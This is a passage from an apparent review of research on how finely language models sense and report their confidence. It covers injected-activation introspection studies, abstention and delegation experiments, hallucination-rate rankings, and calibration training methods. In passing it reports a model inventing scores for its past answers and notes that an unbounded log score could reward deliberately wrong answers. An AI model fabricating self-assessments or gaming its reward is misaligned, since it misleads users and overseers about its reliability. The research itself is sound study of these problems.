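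Singh and colleagues argue that accurate detection is not enough to establish introspection, though they do not conclude that the models lack it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is longer than some limit would detect many injections without representing anything about the model's own thoughts. They want evidence that one process in the model represents a separate one.

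The same objection applies to one attempt to measure how well models report the strength of their beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave a model prompts that contradicted facts it knew, and asked it which of three levels of strength each belief fell into. Llama 3 70B was right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. But Singh and colleagues did as well or slightly better with a simple classifier that saw only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". Familiar names probably go with stronger beliefs, so the model could have used the names to answer too.

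Other researchers dispute how much this weakens the case for introspection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just that change leaking into the reply. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* proposes testing for leakage by varying the strength of the disturbance. If a model detects disturbances too weak to alter its ordinary output, it can't be relying on damage to its own text. The two models tested with calibrated strengths scored exactly at chance, so they showed no sign of detecting the disturbances, either internally or through their own text.

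For confidence, what the signal can distinguish matters more than the disagreement about the word. A general signal that an input is odd could help a model doubt its answer to a strange question, but it would not help the model tell 83% confidence from 89% on two ordinary questions.

### Why a model can hold a signal and not report it

Zou and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that produce these reports. They injected a concept at one of ten words in the prompt, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". The results are averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

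| Model | Named the right position | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

LLaMA's false-alarm rate was 3% when the positions were labeled with letters in alphabetical order and 87% with shuffled digits. The researchers selected the concepts that each model located best, so the hit rates are higher than they would be for concepts in general.

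The researchers found that two groups of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, have different functions. One group, of 32 heads, affects whether the model reports a change. The other, one or two heads in a later layer, helps select the position. When they restored the first group to its undisturbed state, the model mostly answered "none", even though the later heads still carried the right position.

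*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which some features produce "no" by default and evidence of an injection suppresses them. It also reports that removing directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%, so ordinary training may suppress some reports. Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of this in trials where the model denied an injection. In the middle layers, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" than in trials without an injection, but the last layers reduced this ratio. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found the same reduction in three models. It also found that giving Llama 70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75% to 38%, while Qwen 32B did better with the document.

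Olmo 3.1 32B illustrates the difference between sensitivity and willingness to report. In experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues, it identified with high accuracy which of two sentences contained noise, but it rarely said yes when asked whether a single sentence contained noise. A late stage of training had made it more likely to say no when unsure, without making it less sensitive.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could detect inside OLMo 3 32B with what the model could report at different stages of training. Early in training, a probe could identify which of nine sentences the researchers had disturbed with 98.3% accuracy, while the model answered at chance. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. But a probe also performed above chance in networks with random, untrained weights.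 This kind of disturbance is so easy to detect that a model may need little access to the rest of its computation to report it.

### From injected disturbances to ordinary confidence

A coarse confidence report doesn't prove that the signal inside the model is coarse. A model may distinguish two internal states and still write "none" or "95%" for both, because the last steps before the reply favour a default. Reports of anomalies and reports of confidence may also rely on some of the same components. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that components a model uses to detect anomalies also help it report signals that arise naturally, although the models studied had been specially trained to make such reports.

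The hit rates for noticing injected concepts don't show how precisely a model can rate its confidence. Noticing an injection means deciding whether anything is wrong, but rating an answer means placing it on a scale with no undisturbed state for comparison. The strength of an injection also doesn't convert into percentage points of confidence. Models' failure to identify injected content isn't a good guide either, since Gemma's ratings moved in a consistent direction when researchers swapped its stored confidence signal between questions.

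The experiments also differ in the instructions given to the model and the size of the injection. Lindsey told Claude to expect injected thoughts. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 injections produced a reply that suggested awareness of the concept. Kumaran and colleagues never asked Gemma to look for a disturbance, and a vector 3% as long as the usual one was enough to affect its ratings. Rubin and colleagues used injections four times the usual length. Ordinary differences in confidence are much closer in size to Kumaran's small vector than to Rubin's injections, so noticing the large injections is weak evidence that a model can report ordinary differences.

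## How finely models use confidence when they choose to answer, abstain or hand over

A model may write "95%" after two different answers, yet give only one of them when it is allowed to decline. Choices can therefore reveal differences in confidence that are lost when the model reports a round number. But a single choice shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below its threshold for answering. Researchers need hundreds of questions to locate that threshold and measure how abruptly the model switches from declining to answering.

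### The same questions with and without a way out

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which Dharshan Kumaran, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Three of its four phases use the same 1,000 factual questions, and the steering phase uses half of them. Each question has four options, such as four possible winners of the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award.

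In the first phase, the model had to pick an option, and the researchers recorded the token probability of its choice. These probabilities were much too high, so the researchers rescaled them by adjusting the softmax temperature until the probabilities matched success rates on a separate set of questions. For Gemma 3 27B the temperature was 5.1, which would lower a probability of 99% to 71% if there were only one other option. From here on, a model's confidence means this rescaled probability.

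In the second phase, the models received the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt included a warning that some questions might not have a correct option (all of them did) and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained in phase two | Right among the answers it gave | Confidence at which it abstained half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
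| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74.2% |

The accuracies in the fourth column follow from the paper's counts of right, wrong and declined answers. The paper's text gives higher accuracies for Gemma and Qwen, which don't match those counts. GPT-4o's threshold is also doubtful, since the paper's simplest fit, based on confidence alone, puts it at 56%. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

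Abstaining improved Gemma's accuracy less than it might have. The model declined more than a quarter of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only two percentage points higher than when it answered everything.

Confidence still predicted abstention better than the alternatives did. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject matter or the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia. But GPT-4o's confidence alone scored only 0.11 on the pseudo-R², a scale where 0 means that a predictor is useless and 1 that it is perfect.

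### How soft the boundary is

If a model applied a strict rule, it would abstain on every question below its threshold and on none above it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues instead fitted a curve that allows a gradual change:

chance of abstaining = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T)/s))

Here C is the model's confidence, T is the threshold, where the chance is one half, and s is the softness of the boundary. The closer s is to zero, the more the curve looks like a step. For Gemma, on questions of average difficulty, T is 38.6% and s is 18 percentage points, which gives:

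| Distance from the threshold | Abstains when confidence is above it | Abstains when confidence is below it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 43% | 57% |
| 10 points | 36% | 64% |
| 20 points | 25% | 75% |

The 75% abstention rate can't actually occur. The most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%, so Gemma's confidence can never be more than 13.6 points below its threshold. At that lowest confidence, the curve gives an abstention rate of only 68%. Above the threshold, the rate doesn't fall to 10% until confidence reaches about 78%.

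These percentages are shares of questions. Gemma always wrote its most probable token, so it would always make the same choice on a given prompt. But out of 100 different questions where its confidence was about 49%, it would decline about 36 and answer the rest.

With a boundary this soft, small differences in confidence are almost impossible to detect from single choices. If two confidence levels were five points apart, one on each side of the threshold, Gemma would abstain on about 53% of questions at the lower level and 47% at the higher. Comparing one choice from each level would correctly identify the lower one 53% of the time, counting ties as half. Showing that the two abstention rates differ would take about 800 questions at each level.

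The softness also lowers the score far more than rounding does. Suppose the right threshold for a task is 38.6%, and confidence is accurate and spread evenly from 25% to 100%. On the partial-credit scale described earlier, where a right answer earns 1 point, a model with Gemma's curve loses about 0.034 points per question compared with a strict rule. Rounding confidence to steps of five points, with the threshold in the middle of a step, loses about 0.0004 points, roughly an eightieth as much.

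However, the 18 points measure how loosely Gemma's choices follow its measured confidence, and some of that looseness may come from the measurement. The researchers measured confidence with a prompt that had no option to abstain, and Gemma's probabilities shifted when that option was added. Its highest confidence before and after the change had a correlation of 0.58 for questions it answered and 0.40 for those it declined. A model that applied a strict threshold to a hidden signal would produce nearly the same curve if that signal differed from the measured confidence by a standard deviation of about 30 points. The 18 points are therefore better read as a limit on how well an outsider can predict the model's choices from token probabilities than as the precision of the signal the model uses.

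### Pushing the choice from inside

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma towards higher or lower confidence on 500 questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28%. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over the layers where steering worked well.

Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only slightly, from 59.2% under the low-confidence push to 53.7% under the high-confidence one. These figures imply that it was right on about 51% of the extra questions it answered, so it was not much less accurate on those than on the questions it had already been answering.

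Kumaran, Daw and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect of steering came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. They measure a change in confidence as the rise in the best option's probability minus the rise in the abstention option's probability. Gemma abstains exactly when the abstention option has the highest probability, so this measure is almost the same as the choice itself, which makes the 67/26 split less informative than it looks.

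The steering vector has a similar problem, because it may carry a general inclination to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer. The researchers built it by contrasting questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it only slightly did. The experiment shows that something inside Gemma controls abstention and that researchers can adjust it, but it may not be confidence.

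### Following an instructed threshold

Operators would usually want to set the threshold themselves rather than accept the model's own. In the fourth phase, the prompt included a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The model was told to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, give the answer if that likelihood was above the threshold, and otherwise write "5" to ask an all-knowing model for help.

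This instruction barely worked on Gemma at first. The model abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third at higher thresholds. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one under which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. So the wording of a request can affect whether a model applies a threshold at all.

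The fitted curve now has two inputs, the stated threshold and the model's confidence from phase one. Dividing the effect of confidence by the effect of the threshold gives a weight. A weight of 1 would mean that a one-point change in confidence affects the model's decision as much as a one-point change in the threshold. Gemma's weight was 0.66, so if an operator raises the threshold by 10 points, Gemma's confidence has to be about 15 points higher for it to be as likely to answer as before. GPT-4o's confidence has to be only 6 points higher.

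| Model | Weight on its own confidence | Softness, in points of the stated threshold | Stated threshold at which it abstains half the time when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 16.6 | 62% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 39.3 | 96% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 29.3 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 31.0 | 46% |

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have 80% in the last column. The paper gives lower values for Gemma (53.5%), DeepSeek (75.7%) and Qwen (67.1%) because it omits the difficulty term from its formula. The values here include that term for a question of average difficulty. The correction matters most for DeepSeek, which the paper describes as essentially well calibrated but which is much too willing to answer once the term is included. For GPT-4o, difficulty had almost no effect.

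If an operator tells Gemma to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, it should answer when its confidence is 95%. But according to the fitted curve, it abstains about 75% of the time on an average question at that confidence. Stricter instructions made GPT-4o more accurate on the questions it answered, but only by about one percentage point for every ten points added to the threshold.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues suggest that the weights differ because some models implicitly treat errors as worse than needless abstentions. Measurement could also explain part of the variation. The researchers know the stated threshold exactly but measure confidence only indirectly, and errors in a predictor make its effect look smaller. The weight also depends on how the probabilities are rescaled. DeepSeek's were so extreme that they needed a temperature of 29.3, and a different temperature would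 have given a different weight. So 0.66 describes how Gemma's choices relate to one measure of confidence, and it may not mean that Gemma gives its own confidence too little weight.

### Two partial readings of a richer signal

After phase one, the researchers also asked each model to rate its answers with the ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.32 to 0.43.

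Yet the ratings helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for token probability. For Gemma, difficulty and the other outside cues gave a pseudo-R² of 0.084. Adding token probability raised it to 0.143, adding the ratings instead raised it to 0.175, and adding both raised it to 0.207. Gemma's ratings thus predicted its abstentions better than its token probabilities did, although they barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

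To find the source of both measures, the researchers trained probes on Gemma's internal activity at the last token before its answer. The probes explained 39% of the variation in the ratings and 58% of the variation in confidence based on token probability. Adding the other measure to a probe's prediction of either one barely improved the prediction. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that the rating and the token probability are each a partial reading of a richer internal signal. This is almost inevitable for token probability, because the model computes it from the vector at that position. The result for the ratings is more informative, because Gemma gave them later, in reply to a separate prompt.

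The internal activity also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, beyond what the two measures could predict, with an AUROC of 0.77. But it carried no extra information about whether the answer was right. The best probe for correctness reached 0.59, slightly below token probability itself. Reading the activity more finely would therefore help someone predict whether Gemma will answer, but would not catch more of its errors.

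### Passing questions to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed an idea from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a hard test. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate got each one right, so the model can judge how good the teammate is. Each model had already answered all the questions without the option to delegate. The questions came from a set of graduate-level science problems and a set of obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

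A model could play this game reasonably well without any access to its own confidence by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question, its share of symbols and digits, and, for the science problems, human difficulty ratings. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, a measure of how hard the question looks to the model. A partial correlation then shows how strongly the model's choices follow its own earlier performance after accounting for these cues.

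Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly beforehand never exceeded 0.3. For example, at a correlation of 0.3, a model that is right on half of the questions and delegates half would delegate 65% of the questions it would get wrong and 35% of those it would get right.

That ceiling partly reflects the quality of the signal. When Ackerman used token probabilities to separate right answers from wrong ones, AUROCs were between 0.5 and 0.75. If confidence follows bell curves and a model is right half the time, a perfectly strict threshold on a signal with an AUROC of 0.75 would produce a correlation of only 0.37.

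A better test of access is whether the model's choices follow its uncertainty, regardless of whether it was right. Ackerman measured uncertainty by the entropy of the answer probabilities, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when several options have similar probabilities. The partial correlation between choices and entropy reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Even a model that used its uncertainty perfectly wouldn't reach 1, because a yes-or-no choice can't match a continuous quantity. The maximum is about 0.8 if uncertainty follows a bell curve and the choices split evenly.

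### Why good choices rarely made a better team

If a model can identify which questions it can answer, its team should do better than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member alone.

Arithmetic shows how both results can occur. Suppose the model from the example above has a teammate who is also right half of the time, independently of the model. Out of 100 questions, the model keeps 65% of the 50 it can answer, which earns 32.5 points. It delegates 50 questions in total, and the teammate gets half of them right, for a team score of 57.5. That is 7.5 points more than either would score alone. If the teammate is right 70% of the time, the same choices give 67.5, which is worse than delegating everything. A weak signal helps only if the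 model also sets its threshold to suit the teammate.

Many models did not. Nearly all delegated more to better teammates, but some seldom delegated even to a teammate who had been right on every earlier question. OpenAI's models leaned towards answering in almost every test, GPT-5 most strongly. In an interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The same general pattern appeared when the models had no teammate and could only answer or pass, so misjudging the teammate doesn't seem to be the cause.

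The models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the opposite direction from what the models' accuracy would justify. For instance, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. When Claude Opus 4.1 volunteered explanations, it sometimes invented a score for its earlier answers, claiming 22% in one reply and 64% in another, although the prompt hadn't marked those answers.

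In both this game and the abstention study, the answer options compete for probability at the same token with the choice to delegate or abstain, so a strong preference for one option automatically leaves less for that choice. This could link choices to uncertainty even if the model doesn't assess its own confidence. Ackerman ran a version in which selected models first wrote only whether they would answer or delegate, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. The link between their choices and entropy became weaker but generally remained. The abstention study had no such version, so competition for probability may explain some of the relationship it found.

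Choices were more informative than self-reports. Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were of getting each question right, with eight ranges to choose from. In most comparisons, the models' choices in the game followed entropy more closely than these reports did, and followed the visible signs of difficulty less closely.

### What "limited in resolution" rests on

Ackerman's summary describes the models' abilities as "limited in resolution", but the experiment did not measure the smallest difference in confidence that would change a model's choice. The description is based on the modest correlations and poor team scores, which could both have other causes. If a model almost always answers, its choices reveal little about how finely it can sense its uncertainty. Models also changed their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, so their confidence signal may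 have changed between the two tests.

A rough conversion is still possible if we assume that a graded leaning lies behind each choice and that both the leaning and the internal signal follow bell curves. A correlation of 0.5, out of a maximum of 0.8, then implies a correlation of about 0.63 between the leaning and the signal. If the signal has a standard deviation of 20 points, the leaning correctly orders two questions 5 points apart about 56% of the time, and two questions 40 points apart about 87% of the time. This result, for the best model, is much better than the typical link between stated confidence and token probability, but it is still close to guessing for small differences.

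### How often released models guess

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. For current models, the best evidence comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which asks models factual questions and lets them decline. Its "hallucination rate", defined in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. The rate ranges from 0% for a model that declines whenever it would have been wrong to 100% for one that never declines and never gives partial answers.

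In late 2026, the rate was 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second in factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's rate can be calculated from its other scores. It was right on 79% of questions, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% and did not fully answer about 9%, which gives a rate of roughly 57% (12 out of 21).

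The rate depends heavily on policy, meaning how confident a model has to be before it answers, so it doesn't show that the Gemini models know their own limits about fifteen times better. For example, a model might get half of the questions right if it had to answer them all, but toss a coin to decide whether to try each one. It would be right on 25%, wrong on 25% and silent on 50%, so its rate would be 25 out of 75, or 33%. That is far lower than Astra's, even though the model uses no self-knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the ranking, 8%, probably because it declines most questions.

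The rate can even rise as a model improves. If Fable learned the correct answers to some questions it now declines, amounting to 1% of all questions, it would still answer 12% wrongly, but the share it either got wrong or declined would fall from 21% to 20%. Its rate would therefore rise from 57% to 60%.

Developers can change how often a model guesses quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at maximum effort, the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a fall from 60% for GPT-6 Sol to 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, while accuracy rose by 8 points. These figures predate an October revision in which Artificial Analysis (2026) removed easy questions and added new ones, so they aren't directly comparable with later figures. A higher confidence threshold for answering would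 normally lose some right answers if nothing else changed, because some guesses are lucky. Accuracy didn't fall, so the newer models knew more or were better at picking out the guesses that would have failed, but we can't tell which from the rates.

To separate a model's policy on when to answer from its self-knowledge, a tester would have to make the model answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got right. The abstention study's first phase did this for its four models. The published rates for the models people use now measure how often they guess, but not how well they choose when to guess.

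### Longer tasks

These choices each concern one answer to one question, and in the abstention study the models had to answer without reasoning first. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues leave open whether a model working through a long problem uses confidence in the same way to decide when to check a step, go back or give up. An AI agent constantly faces such decisions, and it may also have to judge at the start whether it can finish a task.

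Small errors in confidence matter more in tasks with many steps, because they compound. If a task has 20 independent steps and an agent succeeds at each with a probability of 99%, it finishes the task 82% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 67% of the time. An agent that estimated its chance of finishing from its confidence in each step would have to distinguish 98% from 99%, a difference that would change Gemma's abstention rate by about a fifth of a percentage point. An agent that judged the whole task at once would only have to distinguish 67% from 82%.

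## Whether training makes confidence reports finer

Models that haven't been trained to report confidence mostly state a few round numbers, and training could improve on this in two ways. It could add levels, so that a model that used to write 95% after two different answers now writes 93% after one and 96% after the other. Or it could keep the same number of levels and use them better. A model that writes 90% or 95% almost at random becomes far more useful if it learns to write 30% after doubtful answers and 95% after the rest, but it still has only two levels. ECE and AUROC can improve in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. Counting the distinct values a model uses helps distinguish them, as long as the extra values carry information about whether its answers are correct.

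### Why an honest probability scores best

Most of these training methods use the Brier score. As shown earlier, its expected value rises with the square of the gap between the report and the real chance, so an honest report scores best. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack it. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

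*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that when a model can report only certain values, a proper scoring rule will, under mild conditions, give the highest expected reward to the allowed value just above or just below the real probability. In theory, then, a model trained to report whole percentages should be within one percentage point of the real probability.

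But the incentive for that much precision is tiny. If a model is right 93% of the time and writes 95%, its expected Brier score is only 0.0004 worse than if it had written 93%. Outcomes vary so much that detecting this difference would take about 5,000 graded answers at the usual significance and power. If the model is right 60% of the time and writes 95%, about 60 answers are enough. Training can therefore correct large errors quickly, but small ones barely affect the score.

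### How ConfTuner works

*ConfTuner* applies the Brier score to the model's probabilities for each confidence value:

1. The model answers a question and reaches the point where it has to write its confidence.
2. The method takes the logits of a fixed set of confidence tokens, either 0 to 100 or 0 to 9, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A softmax turns them into probabilities q₀ to q_N, where token i stands for a confidence of i/N.
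3. A grader marks the answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0).
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the sum of qᵢ(y − i/N)² over all the tokens.

Suppose the model gives "95" a probability of 0.5, "90" a probability of 0.3 and "60" a probability of 0.2. If the answer is right, the loss is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.40² = 0.036. If it is wrong, the loss is 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.3 × 0.90² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.766. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the average loss is 0.328. Always reporting "95", "90" or "60" would give average losses of 0.363, 0.330 and 0.240 respectively, so training shifts probability towards "60". The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token nearest the real chance of being right, which would also stop its reports from varying between runs.

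The formula also shows why new confidence levels appear slowly. The loss changes a token's logit in proportion to the token's current probability. If "61" has a probability of 0.001, its logit rises about 200 times more slowly than the logit for "60", although the two values are almost equally good.

The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia. The results below are averages over five tests, four of which used other kinds of questions.

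| Model | Levels in training | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 101 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 10 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

The paper doesn't count the values that the trained models used, but it does compare the two scales on Llama. With 101 levels instead of ten, the ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.041 and the AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.738. These gains are small for ten times as many levels, and the comparison doesn't include repeated training runs to show how much of them is due to chance.

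### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely. Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT added confidence to the score in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method, RLCR, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. A model that is right with probability p and reports a confidence of p scores p² on average, so being right more often still raises its score.

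*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the scoring rule has to be bounded. The log score is also proper, but its penalties can be so large that a model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. If the model has a 50% chance of being right, an honest attempt would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, while the deliberate error would earn 0. Under the bounded Brier score, the honest attempt would earn 0.25.

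Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, counted the distinct confidence values the model Qwen3-8B stated before and after several kinds of training. The expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC figures come from a single training run on mathematics.

| Training | Values used, mathematics | Values used, programming | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
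| None | 34 | 16 | 0.474 | 0.640 |
| Reward for correctness only | 21 | 17 | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 15 | 12 | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO (separate rewards for answer and confidence) | 22 | 10 | 0.222 | 0.846 |

RLCR made the confidence reports much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though the number of distinct values in mathematics fell by more than half. The improvement therefore came from matching confidence levels to answers more accurately. The untrained model used 34 values, but it used most of them rarely, so that count overstates how fine its reports were. By a measure that discounts rare values, all three trained versions had fewer than ten levels.

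The table also shows that most of the fall in ECE didn't require a reward for calibration. Training for correctness alone raised accuracy from 44% to 72%, which brought it closer to the model's already high confidence. RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar material. Among models trained on programming and tested on mathematics, the ECE was 0.170 with RLCR and 0.335 with a reward for correctness alone.

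Fan and colleagues also averaged over the digit probabilities behind each written number, the technique described earlier for recovering finer values. Over three runs, this raised the untrained model's AUROC from 0.644 to 0.765, but RLCR's only from 0.831 to 0.852. The untrained model's written numbers left out much of the information in its digit probabilities, while those written after RLCR captured nearly all of it, even with fewer distinct values.

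### Attempts to add levels

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that reinforcement learning has the same weakness as ConfTuner's loss, because a confidence value the model rarely writes is rarely rewarded. Before training, the three models tested gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. During training with RLCR and two similar methods, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from about 0.72 to 0.66. On separate test questions, however, AUROC was higher after training than before. The training AUROC may be lower because the procedure drops questions on which all attempts are right or all are wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart.

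The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of confidence values the model reports before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target halfway between the share of right answers and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 40 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 0.90 and the wrong ones 0.40. The model trains on 349 examples of each of the 100 possible targets. For wrong answers it learns only the confidence, so it doesn't imitate faulty reasoning. The model then reported about twice as many different values per question during reinforcement learning. On mathematics tests, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and its AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863.

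After CalibSFT alone, the model spread its confidence reports over more values, but the reports were worse at separating correct from incorrect answers on unfamiliar material. AUROC on general questions fell from 0.657 to 0.612, although ECE improved.

The same study trained the model on four scales, which gives the best evidence on how many levels are worth having. All of these results combine CalibSFT with RLCR:

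| Scale | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general questions | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 0.796 | 0.677 | 0.159 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.841 | 0.694 | 0.141 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 | 0.861 | 0.712 | 0.121 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.086 |

Going from ten levels to 21 improved the AUROC by about two points, but going from 21 to 101 added less than half a point. So steps smaller than five percentage points barely improved the model's discrimination. The ECE improved with the finest scale, but by more than rounding to steps of five points would normally explain, so other differences between the training runs probably contributed.

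Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, calculates confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. The model has two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and its confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the total for both. Training adjusts this number directly. In the same mathematics run as above, the ECE was 0.094 and the AUROC 0.933. Across the tests, CREDO gave 372 distinct values in mathematics and 932 in programming. An operator could use CREDO to release only the safest quarter of programming answers, but couldn't do this with DCPO because half of all answers shared its highest value.

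But CREDO's value is an internal probability trained to act as a confidence score. The model doesn't state it, so someone who sees only the text can't use it. Having hundreds of possible values also isn't enough to explain the result. When the researchers applied the same kind of training to an average of digit probabilities, which is also continuous, the AUROC was only 0.671, far below what RLCR achieved with 15 written values.

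### An internal signal or an average record

Training can improve a model's calibration without teaching it to assess any particular answer. If a model is right on 30% of some type of question, it can learn to write 30% every time and be well calibrated on that type. In an early method, Stephanie Lin and colleagues (2022) trained models on targets of this kind, with the same confidence for every question in a category.

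Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, gave each question its own confidence target. They sampled ten answers to the question, counted how many matched the most common one, and looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement. The target was that accuracy, plus or minus a random amount of up to five percentage points. On one set of questions, eight matching answers out of ten corresponded to an accuracy of only about 35%.

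The random amount was meant to stop the model from memorizing a few values, but it also left the last digit of each target with no information. Before training, GPT-4.1 mini's reports clustered at values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and afterwards they varied much more. Steyvers and colleagues don't count the distinct values, but a count would be misleading because the agreement scores behind each set of targets had at most 11 levels.

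| Test questions | Trained on | AUROC before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| University subjects | The same type | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 |
| School mathematics | The same type | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 |
| Trivia | The same type | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | All three types above | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Medicine | All three types above | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
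| Law | All three types above | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

The very large falls in ECE in the first three rows need careful interpretation because the researchers had removed, from both the training and test sets, many questions on which all ten answers agreed. The remaining questions were unusually hard, so the model could reduce its ECE a lot just by learning that it was usually wrong. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that it learned to tell questions apart, and smaller gains carried over to medicine and misconceptions. The gain in law was not statistically significant, and neither was the rise in ECE on misconceptions.

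The skill did not carry over to a second task, in which the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more confident about. Training on this task improved the choices but not the ratings, and training on ratings didn't reliably improve the choices. In law, for example, the model chose the question with the more consistent answers 55% of the time before training, 50% after training on ratings, and 71% after training on both tasks. Llama 3.1 70B also did not transfer either skill, and training on both tasks improved its ratings but not its choices.

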